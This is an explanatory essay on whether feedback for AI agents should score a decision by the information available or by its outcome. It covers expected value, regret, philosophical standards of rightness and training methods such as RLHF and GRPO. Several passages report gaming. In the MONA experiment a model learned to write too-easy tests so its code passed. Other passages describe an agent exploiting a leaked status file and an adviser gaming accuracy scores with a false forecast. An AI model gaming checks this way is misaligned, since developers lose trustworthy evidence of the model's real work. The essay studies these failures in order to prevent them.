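# Judging AI decisions by the information available or by the outcome

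## What it means to judge a decision by its information or by its result

People and AI systems often have to act before they know how things will turn out. Someone judging a decision later can consider how good it was given the information available at the time or what resulted from it, and the two judgments can conflict. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by calling other software, has to export a set of records and can use either of two tools. Tool A works 90% of the time, tool B works 60% of the time, and they cost the same. The agent has a long log of past runs that shows both rates. It picks tool A, which fails.

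The agent's developers will usually give this run feedback (a score, rating or comparison that they use to train or assess the agent). A low score would fit what happened, but a high score would fit the choice, because A was the better bet and the log showed no sign of trouble. The dispute is over whether the evaluator (the person or model that gives the feedback) should try to measure the result or the quality of the choice.

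### The two quantities

Both ways of judging a decision have short formulas. In them, a is the action and w is how the world turned out, which here means whether each tool was working at that moment. U(a, w) is the value of taking action a in world w. I is the decision-time information, meaning what the agent knew or could reasonably have found out when it acted.

- Expected value, or ex ante value, is E[U(a, w) | I]: the average worth of the action's possible results, each counted in proportion to its probability given I.
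- Realized value, or ex post value, is U(a, w): the worth of what happened after the action.

If a finished export counts as 1 and a failed one as 0, picking A has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and picking B has 0.6. The export failed in this run, so the realized value is 0. Expected value depends on the stakes as well as the odds. If A's rare failures also wiped out the records, and that loss counted as −10, A's expected value would drop to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1, and B would be the better choice even though A still works more often.

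The "| I" matters because an expected value depends on what the agent knows. INFORMS's *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026) recounts that Ronald Howard, who coined the term "decision analysis", wrote every probability with the person's state of information attached, because he took a probability to describe what someone knows. Two agents with different logs can have different expected values for the same tool at the same moment, but the realized value is the same whatever either of them knew.

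Crossing the choice with the result gives four combinations:

| Choice | Result | Expected value | Realized value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (good decision) | works | 0.9 | 1 |
| A (good decision) | fails | 0.9 | 0 |
| B (bad decision) | works | 0.6 | 1 |
| B (bad decision) | fails | 0.6 | 0 |

In the middle two rows, realized value ranks an agent that picked B and was lucky above an agent that picked A and was unlucky, though most people would rather have the second agent export their records tomorrow. If the tools fail independently, a side-by-side test of the two agents produces this reversal in 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% of cases. Decision analysts treat the distinction between a good decision and a good outcome as elementary. GDRC's *A Lexicon of Decision Making* illustrates it with a lottery, where the winner has had a good outcome but may or may not have made a good decision in buying the ticket.

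*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested almost exactly this case in 256 synthetic tasks. Each task had a more reliable tool (80 to 93% success on record) and a less reliable one (50 to 70%), and the experiment covered all four combinations of tool and outcome. A language model read one finished run and wrote a lesson from it. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson alongside the full log and chose a tool for the next run. After a chance failure of the better tool, the models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of next runs when they had the lesson, and in 0.4% when they had an irrelevant note. After a lucky success of the worse tool, the corresponding effect was close to zero, but Nakayashiki does not take this as proof that no harm occurred.

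Some of that switching may be sensible. The effect was about 18 percentage points in tasks whose log didn't show whether failures were independent, and about 4 points in tasks whose log showed that they were. In the first kind of task, a recent failure could be a sign that the tool is currently broken. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, use cards to illustrate the general point. Someone who knows nothing about a deck learns about it from each draw, while someone who knows that it is an ordinary deck and puts each card back learns nothing. A result can therefore be a good reason to choose differently next time, even though it doesn't make the last choice any worse.

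### What the other option would have done

A's failure does not by itself show that B was the better pick. ELITE Leadership Institute's *What's a Good Decision?* (2016) points out that managers see only the results of the alternative they chose and usually cannot tell what a rejected one would have brought. If A and B fail independently, B would have worked in 60% of the cases where A fails, and the export would have been lost either way in the other 40%.

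When a task can be run more than once, developers can try each option and see which turns out best. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) describes a training method that runs a model with every available kind of advice, grades each output against the correct answer, and records which advice gave the best result. Ties go to the option of changing nothing. This produces a hindsight-best label, which records only whether an action was the best one given what is now known.

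*Gather or Act?* (Ruzbahani, 2026) gives a clear example of what such a label misses. The readings from one group of sensors in a chemical plant stop changing, either because a network link has failed or because a module has frozen. The two faults look identical from the control room, but tracing the link takes two minutes and would show which one occurred. The wrong repair leaves the plant drifting towards a shutdown.

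In a made-up example, the two causes are equally likely, the right repair is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and tracing the cause before making the right repair is worth 0.9 because of the delay. Guessing has an expected value of 0.5, so tracing the cause first is better. But once the cause is known, making the right repair immediately would have been worth 1, so tracing would never be labeled the best choice in hindsight.

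Plain realized value does not have this fault. Over many incidents the guessers average 0.5 and the tracers 0.9, the same as their expected values, so realized value is here an unbiased score of expected value. Its weakness is variance, the scatter that chance adds to each score. Ruzbahani proves more generally that costs computed under the true cause have the same average as costs weighted over both possible causes, provided that the probabilities are correct and the simulation of the other cause is faithful, and that the weighted costs scatter less. In simulated plant faults, switching the labels from true-cause costs to weighted costs changed the answer to "investigate or act?" in 15% of ambiguous decisions, and in 22% in a set that Ruzbahani had weighted towards decisive cases.

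### Three standards of rightness

Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters*, separated several senses in which an act can be wrong, and The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* quotes and discusses his definitions. Three of them bear on feedback:

- An act is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing that the agent's beliefs about the relevant facts were true.
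- It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing the truth of what the available evidence gives decisive reasons to believe.
- It is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts.

Picking A was right relative to the agent's beliefs and the evidence, but wrong relative to the facts if B was working at that moment. If the agent instead never opens the log, assumes for no good reason that B is more reliable, and calls B, its choice is right relative to its beliefs but wrong relative to the evidence. The choice is also right relative to the facts if A happens to be down and B is up.

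Parfit's definitions fit any moral theory. The two formulas fit the narrower case in which the agent's only task is to produce as much value as it can. In that case, the standards differ only in what replaces I. If I is the agent's beliefs or the available evidence, the formula gives the expected value by that standard. If I is all the facts, including how w turned out, only one possibility is left to average over, so expected value equals realized value.

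Feedback that scores a decision by its expected value, given the information available at the time, applies the evidence-relative standard. Realized value and hindsight-best labels both apply the fact-relative standard, though realized value covers only the chosen action and a hindsight-best label compares it with the alternatives. A luck-adjusted score starts from the realized result and subtracts the estimated contribution of chance, so it uses facts to reach the evidence-relative answer. In the two-tool case, the result of A's failure was 0.9 below the choice's expected value. All of that shortfall was bad luck, so the adjustment adds back 0.9.

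Belief-relative feedback is harder to give, because the evaluator needs to know what the system believed. An evaluator could read the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers, but that reasoning can misrepresent what drove the output, as *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) warns. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) instead fits a statistical model to an agent's choices. One number in the model measures how closely those choices follow expected value as the agent itself judges it, starting at zero for an agent that chooses at random. An agent could score well on this measure and still have poor beliefs.

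Philosophers disagree about whether anyone has to pick one standard. Parfit thought that people ought to use all of these senses and would disagree needlessly if they did not. Graham replies in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* that a conscientious person who wonders what it would be wrong to do is asking a single question, and that the standards are competing answers to it. In his test case, Chen flips a light switch to help a friend find her wallet. All of Chen's evidence indicates that this is harmless, but someone has wired the switch to a bomb, which kills twenty people. Graham gives a qualified defence of the view that Chen acts wrongly, and adds that she is not to blame.

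### What the score is for

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model to produce outputs with high predicted reward more often. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this procedure complex because it needs extra networks for reward and value. When an agent has a checkable task, such as an export, a program can supply the reward by testing whether the export succeeded.

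Someone who rates advice before anybody has followed it is in effect estimating its expected value. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this foresight and contrasts it with hindsight, where the evaluator first observes what came of the advice. So ordinary RLHF often leans towards judging advice by its expected value, and an automatic test of the result leans towards judging it by its actual outcome, whether or not the developers meant to choose between them.

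In training, a single unfair score does little harm. A low reward for the failed run makes picking A slightly less likely, but the nine runs in ten where A works make it more likely. The result depends on which choice the scores favor on average, and on how many runs it takes for that average to show.

Comparing two systems is a different task, and it often relies on far fewer runs. *Instrumenting Failure*, which covers games of hidden information such as poker, objects to ranking players by win rate because poor decisions still win some hands. Results remain the usual measure in at least one field. In *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines*, Du (2026) reviewed agents that build machine-learning models automatically and found none that reported structured measures of their intermediate decisions. Helzner thinks results can measure decision quality only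 under strong assumptions, for instance that the decision-maker has proper incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. He also concedes that judging the decisions themselves can be expensive. His own test on insurance claims had no key of correct choices, and building one would have meant paying experts who might well disagree.

Blame depends on considerations that have little to do with how good the decision was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus crashes in a freak accident and the teenager dies. Some utilitarians hold that Alice acted wrongly, because actual consequences determine what is right, but that nobody should blame her. Baron and Hershey see a case for basing punishment on the harm caused. What a person knew is usually hard to find out, so the severity of the harm is a clue to negligence,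 and such a rule may set clearer precedents. An evaluator could accept these views on blame and punishment and still give the failed run with A full marks as training feedback.

### Three positions and five disputes

The encyclopedia entry *Consequentialism* (2020) treats the best actual outcome as the goal and the best expected outcome as the means to it. People who accept this can still disagree about what to score. Some would score the action's expected value given the information available at the time, and others would score the value it actually produced. A third position is to score the result after subtracting the estimated effect of luck.

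The two approaches differ on five points. The first is whether luck should count in praise and blame, which philosophers discuss as moral luck. The second is whether evaluators can set aside a result they already know, which researchers study in experiments on outcome bias. The third is whether anyone can trust a prediction of an action's value when the AI being assessed has helped to shape that prediction. The fourth is the statistical question of how many results it takes to tell skill from luck. The fifth is what counts as available information, because it includes what the system could reasonably have found out, and somebody has to decide how much that is.

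## The case for judging by the information available

When the agent in the export example picked tool A, it could consider the log, the two success rates and how bad it would be to lose the records, but not the failure, which hadn't happened yet. It had no information that would have let it pick A on days when A works and B on days when A is down. People who would score a decision by its expected value base their argument on this. A score that depends on whether A was working that day depends on something the agent had no way to respond to.

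Baron and Hershey argue that information that arrives only after a decision is irrelevant to the decision's quality, because it has no direct bearing on the advice anyone could have given beforehand or on the lesson to draw afterwards. Advice such as "Don't pick the tool that is about to fail" helps only someone who can foresee the failure. They quote the decision researcher Ward Edwards, who called a decision a bet and wrote that evaluating it "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome".

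An evaluator who judges by the information available can still criticize the agent, perhaps for not making a test call before it started the export. Baron and Hershey observe that a bad result draws attention to options nobody considered and facts nobody gathered, but that such complaints are equally true when the result is good. An evaluator who marks the agent down for skipping the test call therefore also has to do so when the export works.

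### When a result is evidence about the choice

Baron and Hershey accept that evaluators should consider the result in some cases, because it can be a clue to what the decision-maker knew. They sort information by who has it. Actor information is what only the decision-maker knew, judge information is what only the evaluator knows (including the result), and joint information is what both know. Suppose a nurse leaves a bed rail down and the patient falls out. The nurse could see whether the patient was alert or sleeping fitfully, and the evaluator couldn't. The fall makes it more likely that the patient was sleeping fitfully, in which case leaving the rail down was a worse decision.

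In the export example, the outcome can be strong evidence of how an agent made its decision. Suppose half of a company's agents read the log and pick A, the other half skip it and pick B, and the evaluator learns only whether each export worked. Agents that read the log and fail account for 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% of all runs, while agents that skip it and fail account for 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. Four in five failures therefore come from agents that skipped the log, so the evaluator has good reason to be suspicious of a failed run. But if the evaluator can see that the agent opened the log, read both rates and picked A, the failure is no longer a reason for suspicion.

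So results are most useful when the decision-maker knew much that the evaluator doesn't, and when the evaluator has little other evidence. Baron and Hershey think this applies especially to decision-makers who have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. If we know only that a space shuttle has exploded, bad decisions are a reasonable first guess at the cause. Results can also improve an estimate of how often a tool works, as with the deck of cards. Neither use makes the result part of what the evaluator is trying to measure.

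Developers of AI agents often have a full record of what an agent read and which tools it called. They can therefore see much of the information that, in a human manager's case, only the manager would have. This leaves less for them to learn about the decision from its result. The record may still omit why the agent chose as it did, so the result is sometimes still informative.

### Jackson's drug case

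The philosopher Frank Jackson published the best-known example supporting this position in 1991, and Spelman (2017) quotes it in full in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*. Jill is a doctor whose patient, John, has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A is very likely to relieve it but won't cure it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. Almost everyone agrees she should prescribe A.

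Jackson gives no figures, so suppose a complete cure is worth 1, partial relief 0.9 and death 0. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that A is certain to bring partial relief.

| Drug | Value if B is the cure | Value if C is the cure | Expected value | Chance of being best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

Suppose developers train a medical model on cases like this with hindsight-best labels, which score a prescription 1 if it turns out to have been the best available and 0 otherwise. Drug A always scores 0, because one of the other two would have done better. B and C each score 1 half the time. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to do whatever scores higher, so this one would learn to risk patients' lives by prescribing B or C instead of A. About 50 of every 100 patients would die, and each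 death would get the same score of 0 as a case in which A relieved the patient.

Realized value again avoids the problem. Treating a hundred patients with A produces a total value of 90, and treating a hundred with B produces about 50. A single patient on B does better than a single patient on A half the time, but B's chance of coming out ahead falls quickly as the number of patients grows. If patients recover independently, ten patients on B do better in total than ten on A only when all ten recover, which happens about once in a thousand tries. Jackson's case is therefore a strong objection to hindsight-best labels, but the only problem it shows with plain realized value is that single results are noisy.

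It doesn't even count against every comparison made in hindsight. The label fails because it discards how much better the best option was. An evaluator could record that gap, which decision theorists call regret:

regret = (value of the best option in hindsight) − (value of the option chosen)

Drug A always has a regret of 0.1. Drug B has a regret of 0 half the time and 1 half the time, for an average of 0.5, so A has the lower average regret. Regret is the value of the best option in hindsight minus the value of the chosen option. The agent's choice doesn't affect the value of the best option, so the action with the lowest average regret is always the one with the highest expected value.

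Hindsight-best labels can also favor the right option. In the export example, A is at least tied for best in 94% of cases and B in 64%. The labels mislead when a cautious option is nearly always good but almost never the best. This is often true of asking for more information, making a backup and handing a task to a person, and developers would not want training to discourage these actions.

### Whether obligation follows the evidence or the facts

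Jackson wrote the case as an objection to a moral theory, not a training method. According to that theory, the right act is the one that in fact has the best consequences. This implies that Jill acts wrongly when she prescribes A, since another drug would have cured John, and Jackson took this as a reason to reject the theory. In his alternative, as Graham describes it, whether an act is right depends on what the agent believes about the situation and on how good the possible results really are.

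Michael Zimmerman instead ties obligation mainly to the agent's evidence. His *Living with Uncertainty* (2008) defends the Prospective View, which holds that people ought to take the prospectively best option. He means the view to fit any theory of what makes an option good. Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, explains that in its simple form this is the option with the greatest expected value, where the probabilities are the degrees of belief that the agent's evidence warrants. Zimmerman assigns a value of 50 to a complete cure, 40 to a partial cure and −100 to death, so the safe drug has an expected value of 40 and each risky one has −25.

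His argument starts from the premise that a morally conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong. A conscientious Jill would prescribe the safe drug. If obligation depended on the facts, she would know that prescribing it was wrong, because she knows that one of the other drugs is better. So obligation can't depend on the facts.

Jill's certainty is essential here. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* explains why a more ordinary case would not be enough. A doctor who is unsure whether a risky drug would be best for her patient, and withholds it, can accept the fact-based view and think that she doesn't know what she ought to do. She hasn't chosen anything she believes to be wrong, whereas Jill has if the fact-based view is correct.

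Graham, who defends the fact-based view, denies that a conscientious person would avoid every act she believes to be wrong. In *Moral Decision Guides*, Smith (2022) reports his argument that some wrongs are more serious than others, and that killing John is far worse than curing him only partly. A conscientious Jill would therefore accept a small wrong to avoid the risk of a terrible one. The figures above can illustrate this if we measure a wrong's seriousness by how far the act falls short of the best one available. A is then certain to be a wrong of 0.1, while B has an even chance of being no wrong or a wrong of 1.

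Graham thinks the "ought" in "Jill ought to prescribe A, the safe drug" is pragmatic, meaning that it tells people how to pursue whatever goals they have. The devil could use the same "ought" in deciding to cause a plague because it would bring more suffering than an earthquake. Smith finds this implausible, because people would say that Jill morally ought to prescribe the safe drug even if she had no interest in acting morally. Graham later tied the "ought" to the goals that Jill ideally should have. Smith answers that these are moral goals, so the "ought" is still moral.

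Spelman appeals to how people talk about such choices afterwards. When Jill learns that B was the cure, she might well say, "I should have prescribed B." She would not say that she had violated a moral obligation by prescribing A. Spelman concludes that moral obligation doesn't depend on the facts, and then argues that it depends on the agent's beliefs. This evidence is suggestive, but a defender of the fact-based view can reply that Jill wouldn't say she had violated an obligation because that sounds like admitting blame, and she isn't to blame.

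Graham also rejects the complaint that a fact-based theory is useless to someone who doesn't know the facts. A purely selfish person might come to believe that well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. On that view, her well-being depends on the pleasure and pain she actually has, whatever she expected. She can still estimate the pleasure and pain each option might bring, weigh the possibilities with a sensible decision theory, and act on the answer. Graham argues that a conscientious person can use a fact-based moral theory in the same way.

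With this reply, the two sides nearly agree on feedback. Zimmerman and Graham both weigh the possible results and would have Jill prescribe the safe drug. Graham even holds that Chen, in his light-switch case, would have deserved blame for not flipping the switch, given her evidence. People on either side can use expected value to score Jill's choice if they want to encourage her to choose the same way next time. The philosophers still disagree about whether to call her choice right, but developers can decide how to score it without settling that question.

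### A score that ignores results

Helzner applies the same reasoning to language models, arguing that a key listing how each option turned out "measures the wrong thing" when it is used to assess a model's choices. The key is affected by luck and may also reflect information that the decision-maker never had, in which case a sensible choice can score badly and a careless one can score well.

His alternative, a measure of how closely an agent's choices follow expected value, rests on a model in which the agent picks option r with probability

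P(r) = exp(α · η_r) / Σ exp(α · η_s),

where η_r is the option's expected value according to the agent's own beliefs and preferences, and the sum runs over all the options on offer. The number α is the agent's sensitivity to expected value. In the drug case, with expected values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, an agent with α = 0 picks A a third of the time. At α = 5 it picks A 79% of the time, and at α = 10 it does so 96% of the time. Whether any patient lived or died never enters the calculation.

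Helzner tried the method on two older language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models chose which of several insurance claims to send for investigation and which of several gambles to take. The gambles had prizes from $0 to $3, and some had unclear odds. Each model made about 300 choices of each kind at each of five temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is).

GPT-4o followed expected value less closely as the temperature rose. On the gambles, its estimated α fell from about 110 at the lowest temperature to about 52 at the highest. The probability that α declined overall was 0.98 for the gambles and 0.99 for the insurance claims. The results for Claude were inconclusive, and Helzner calculates that his insurance test would probably have missed a decline as large as GPT-4o's. He doesn't rank GPT-4o and Claude, because α depends on the statistical model fitted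 and the tasks used.

More randomness would be expected to make GPT-4o follow expected value less closely, so the finding mainly shows that the measure responds as it should. The measure is harder to use as feedback. Helzner needed hundreds of choices to estimate α, so it can be used to grade an agent's general habits but not a particular run. It also doesn't test whether the agent's beliefs are justified, and in this application the choices contained too little information to recover what the models believed. Developers who want an agent to read the log properly need feedback on whether its beliefs fit the evidence.

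### Approval before the results come in

Process supervision is the closest match to this position in the training of language models. The evaluator gives feedback on the individual steps of a model's work, whereas outcome supervision scores only the final result. If a model solves a mathematics problem with two errors that happen to cancel out, it gets full marks under outcome supervision but not under process supervision. With an agent, the evaluator can read a proposed plan or tool call and approve or reject it before anything runs, so the result can't influence the judgment. An evaluator who grades the steps after seeing the result may be influenced by it, as Baron and Hershey's subjects were.

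Farquhar, Varma, Lindner and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this in *MONA*. Their method rewards each step for its immediate effect and for how promising an overseer judges it to be, and it doesn't pass rewards from later steps back to earlier ones. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model when its program passed the tests, taught it to write tests that were too easy. The model did not learn to do this when the overseer's judgment of the tests replaced that later reward.

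This supports approval, but for a different reason from Baron and Hershey's. The easy tests were a reliable way to get a high score without doing the job, rather than good luck, and approval helped because it cut the link between the tests and the later reward. Like any use of advance approval, the method also has a drawback. The agent gets no credit for an unusual step that would have worked out well for reasons the overseer didn't foresee.

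### The estimate may be wrong

The main objection to scoring decisions by expected value is that somebody has to estimate it, and the estimate may be bad. Jackson tells his readers the odds, but an evaluator looking at a real plan has to work out what could happen, how likely each possibility is and how much it matters.

Smith shows how serious this can be with a medical case of her own. Harry's patient, Renee, has a moderately serious tremor. He can do nothing or give one of two treatments. He knows the possible outcomes of each option but has no idea how likely they are. The worst outcome has a value of −30 if he does nothing, −110 with the first treatment and −160 with the second. A reliable senior colleague tells him that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value, but not which treatment does. Smith thinks a conscientious Harry would still do nothing, because he can't justify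 risking the loss of one of Renee's hands.

Harry deliberately chooses something he knows is wrong by Zimmerman's standard, just as Jill chose something she knew was wrong by the fact-based one. Smith argues that if Jill's case refutes the fact-based view, Harry's refutes the Prospective View, and that a similar case could be made against any standard that takes some information to apply. She concludes that Zimmerman's argument is defective. Zimmerman answers that people in Harry's position ought to do whatever is prospectively best, whether or not they know what that is, and he admits that this is unhelpful.

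An evaluator in Harry's position has the same difficulty, because without the probabilities they can't calculate an expected value to use as a score. Caution is a poor substitute for that score. On the figures Smith gives for what only the colleague knows, doing nothing has an expected value of −24 and the first treatment has +7, so an evaluator who rewarded Harry for avoiding the worst case would reward the worse choice.

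A wrong estimate can also be harder to correct than an unlucky result. Suppose the export agent's evaluator relies on an outdated manual and believes that tool A works only half the time. It then scores every choice of A at 0.5 and every choice of B at 0.6, so training teaches the agent to prefer B. More runs don't help, because the evaluator repeats the same mistake each time. Scores based on outcomes would be 0 or 1 on each run, but over many runs they would average about 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B.

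The evaluator could avoid this by periodically checking the estimates against past results and correcting them. This is consistent with Baron and Hershey's argument, because the evaluator uses results to learn the odds and still scores each choice by the odds. It works well for a tool that agents call thousands of times. For a plan that nobody has tried, the evaluator has no record, and the agent that proposed the plan may be the main source of information about its chance of success.

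## The case for judging by what happened

An evaluator who only checks whether each export finished doesn't need a manual or any other source to estimate how often the tools work, because over many runs each tool's scores average out to its expected value.

The general argument has four steps:

1. Take all the cases in which the system has the same decision-time information I and takes the same action a. The world turns out differently from case to case, and each way w comes up with probability P(w | I).
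2. The evaluator scores each case by its realized value, U(a, w).
3. The action's average score is then the sum of P(w | I) × U(a, w) over all the ways the world can turn out. That sum is E[U(a, w) | I], the action's expected value.
4. A system that always picks the action with the highest average score, given its information, therefore picks the action with the highest expected value.

An evaluator who scores results never has to estimate a probability or list what could go wrong, because over many cases each possible outcome occurs in proportion to its probability. The evaluator can therefore agree with Baron and Hershey about what makes a decision good and disagree only about how to measure it.

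The argument carries over to reinforcement learning. After each attempt, a standard algorithm makes the action taken more or less likely, in proportion to the attempt's score. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows the usual formula, which gives an unbiased estimate of the right adjustment even when the correct answer to a question is partly random. Developers often subtract a baseline from the score, such as the average score of other attempts at the same task. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the classical reason why this is safe: if the other attempts' scores don't depend on this one, subtracting their average makes the adjustments vary less without changing their average. With a baseline of 0.75, a success counts +0.25 and a failure −0.75, which averages +0.15 for A and −0.15 for B.

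Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a fairly small language model on real events in this way. The model read headlines about a question from the betting site Polymarket and stated a probability. Its reward depended on how far that probability was from what happened, and it was never told what the right probability would have been. The best version, which also trained on 100,000 computer-generated questions and combined seven answers to each test question, had an average squared error of 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's older o1 model and 0.151 for Polymarket's own prices. So the model learned something useful from results alone, but the market's estimates, which were available beforehand, were more accurate.

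### Scores that lose the size of the result

The argument requires scores to be proportional to value, although adding the same constant to every score does no harm. Suppose a safe action always yields 0.5, while a gamble yields 1 with probability 51% and −10 with probability 49%. The gamble's expected value is 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × (−10) = −4.39. Over a hundred decisions, the safe action yields 50 and the gamble loses about 439.

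Suppose that the evaluator looks at one result of each and marks the better one. The gamble gets the mark whenever it succeeds, so it wins 51% of the comparisons. A reward model trained on these marks would rate the gamble slightly higher, and reinforcement learning would push the system towards gambling. More comparisons would only make the wrong ranking more certain, because each comparison counts as one mark whether the gamble wins by 0.5 or loses by 10.5.

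Comparisons are common in RLHF, and they do this damage when raters compare the actions by their realized results. If raters instead compare the two actions beforehand by expected value, a competent rater would pick the safe action every time.

A training algorithm can also discard the size of a result without anyone intending it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training language models, samples several attempts at a task and subtracts their average score from each score. In its standard form, it then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Gao and colleagues note that with two attempts, this division leaves only the sign of the difference, which shows which attempt did better. If one attempt is the safe action and the other is the gamble, the gamble gets +1 when it wins and −1 when it loses, for an average of +0.02.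 Without the division, it gets +0.25 or −5.25, for an average of about −2.4.

Bereket and Leskovec showed that the division does harm in practice. They trained models to state the probability of random events and rewarded them based on the probability they had given to the actual outcome. In a simulation with 20 kinds of event whose true rates were known, standard GRPO trained the model to state the lowest probability it could for every kind with a true rate below one half, and the highest for every kind with a rate above it. GRPO without the division produced accurate probabilities, as did two other algorithms.

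They found the same pattern when they trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, on laboratory data about whether disrupting a gene strongly affects a cell. The average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.29 with the division and about 0.04 without it. The model's yes-or-no predictions were right about two thirds of the time either way, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. The division widens the gap because a confident model's scores scatter widely when the unlikely result occurs. Dividing by that scatter shrinks the large penalties that should have made the model less confident.

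Turtel and colleagues had the same problem. After they removed the division, the share of forecasts below 10% or above 90% fell from 39.3% to 7.9%, but the model sometimes switched languages or wrote gibberish.

Pass marks raise a similar problem. A common way to train a model is to collect many attempts, keep the successful ones and teach the model to imitate them. When results come in degrees, developers have to decide which ones pass. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) compares two ways of deciding. The first passes any result above a threshold. The second rescales each result to a number between 0 and 1 and passes it with that probability. An action's pass rate then equals the average of its rescaled results, so the action with the highest expected value passes most often.

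| How the evaluator scores | Safe action | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Average realized value | 0.5 | −4.39 |
| Share of comparisons won | 49% | 51% |
| Share of results above a threshold of 0.6 | 0% | 51% |
| Pass rate under Russo's random label | 95% | 51% |

Thresholds sometimes help. Russo gives an example with 99 actions whose results average 0.5 but tend to land near 0 or 1, and one good action that reliably yields about 0.9. With a moderately high threshold, the good action nearly always passes and the others mostly don't, so the model learns faster than it would from the random label. But at a threshold of 0.99, the good action passes about 1.5% of the time and a typical volatile one about 6%, so imitating the passes makes the model worse.

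### Cases and costs that nobody counts

Many organizations look closely at a decision only after something has gone wrong. Suppose an agent runs 90 exports with tool A, which fails 10% of the time, and 10 with tool B, which fails 40% of the time. It can expect about nine failures with A and four with B. A reviewer who reads only the incident reports could wrongly conclude that A is less reliable. Counting how often each tool was used corrects this error but still leaves out the gains, so an action that usually brings large benefits and occasionally causes a small incident will look worse than doing nothing.

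Looking only at successes can also mislead. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) studies systems that learn which actions usually came before a desired result. In its simplest example, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while one of two gambles sometimes gives 1 but averages −2.5. Among the recorded attempts that ended with a reward of 1, two thirds used the safe action and one third used this gamble. A system that copies those attempts will take the gamble a third of the time and average −0.17, however much data it has.

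Russo shows that learning from successes need not go so badly. If the success label tracks value, as the random label does, then with enough data, imitating the successes never lowers performance. In the export example, when an agent picks each tool half the time, 60% of its successful runs use A. If it copies those runs, it picks A 60% of the time, and further rounds raise this to 69% and then 77%. The failures still have an effect, because B's more frequent failures leave fewer successes with B to copy. The gambling example went wrong mainly because the label hid how much the gamble loses when it fails.

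This method learns slowly when the options have similar success rates. Russo calculates that when two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round of imitation closes only 1% of the gap between picking at random and always picking the better action.

Training programs can also drop cases automatically. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all succeeded or all failed, so developers may discard such groups. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that in the remaining groups, the estimate of how far a correct answer beats the average is biased, and that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias. For groups of four exports with tool A, about two thirds of groups would be dropped because every export worked. In the rest, A would appear to work 71% of the time instead of 90%. This affects the training itself less, because a group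 with identical scores would have produced no adjustment anyway, but anyone who used the remaining groups to estimate A's reliability would badly underestimate it.

Even if the evaluator counts every case, the score may cover only part of each result. An export can finish but leave the database with damage that may go unnoticed for weeks. If the score records only whether the export finished, training a system on it doesn't discourage the damage. Adding more cases doesn't help, because the average still measures only how often exports finish. Similarly, the model in the MONA experiment that learned to write easy tests produced programs that passed, but passing was only part of what the developers wanted.

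Advice is also hard to judge by its outcome, because the evaluator sees only the result of the option that the user chose. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) explains that ordinary rewards for accurate forecasts fail to encourage honest forecasts when the user always follows the advice. Suppose option X works 60% of the time and option Y works 1% of the time. An adviser who forecasts honestly sends the user to X, whose result is hard to predict. An adviser who claims that X never works and that Y works 1% of the time sends the user to Y. When Y fails as predicted, that adviser gets an excellent score for accuracy, because nobody tests the false claim about X.

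Rewarding the adviser for the value of the result removes this incentive, since recommending X earns 0.6 on average and recommending Y earns 0.01. But the evaluator still learns nothing about an option that nobody tries. One remedy is for the user to choose each option some of the time, though the user gets a worse result whenever that option is bad.

### Knowing the answer in advance

Steps 1 and 3 also assume that the system acts only on information it would have when making a real decision. Suppose the agent can read a status file during training that shows whether A is working, but the file will not exist once the agent is in use. The agent can score very well by reading the file and never learn to use the log.

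This kind of leak happens easily with questions about past events, because the answers already exist. Turtel and colleagues gave their model only headlines published before each forecast date. They also went through the training questions once, in date order, because a model that saw a question again after learning its answer simply memorized the outcome. For the final test, they used questions dated after the last training answer was known, and had another model check for headlines that revealed the answer.

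### Systems that know more than their evaluators

Scoring results helps most when the agent knows something the evaluator doesn't. Suppose the agent has noticed that certain error messages appear before one export in ten, and that A then works only 20% of the time. A's overall success rate is still 90%, because it works about 98% of the time when there is no warning. An agent that switches to B after a warning completes 94% of its exports, compared with 90% for an agent that always uses A.

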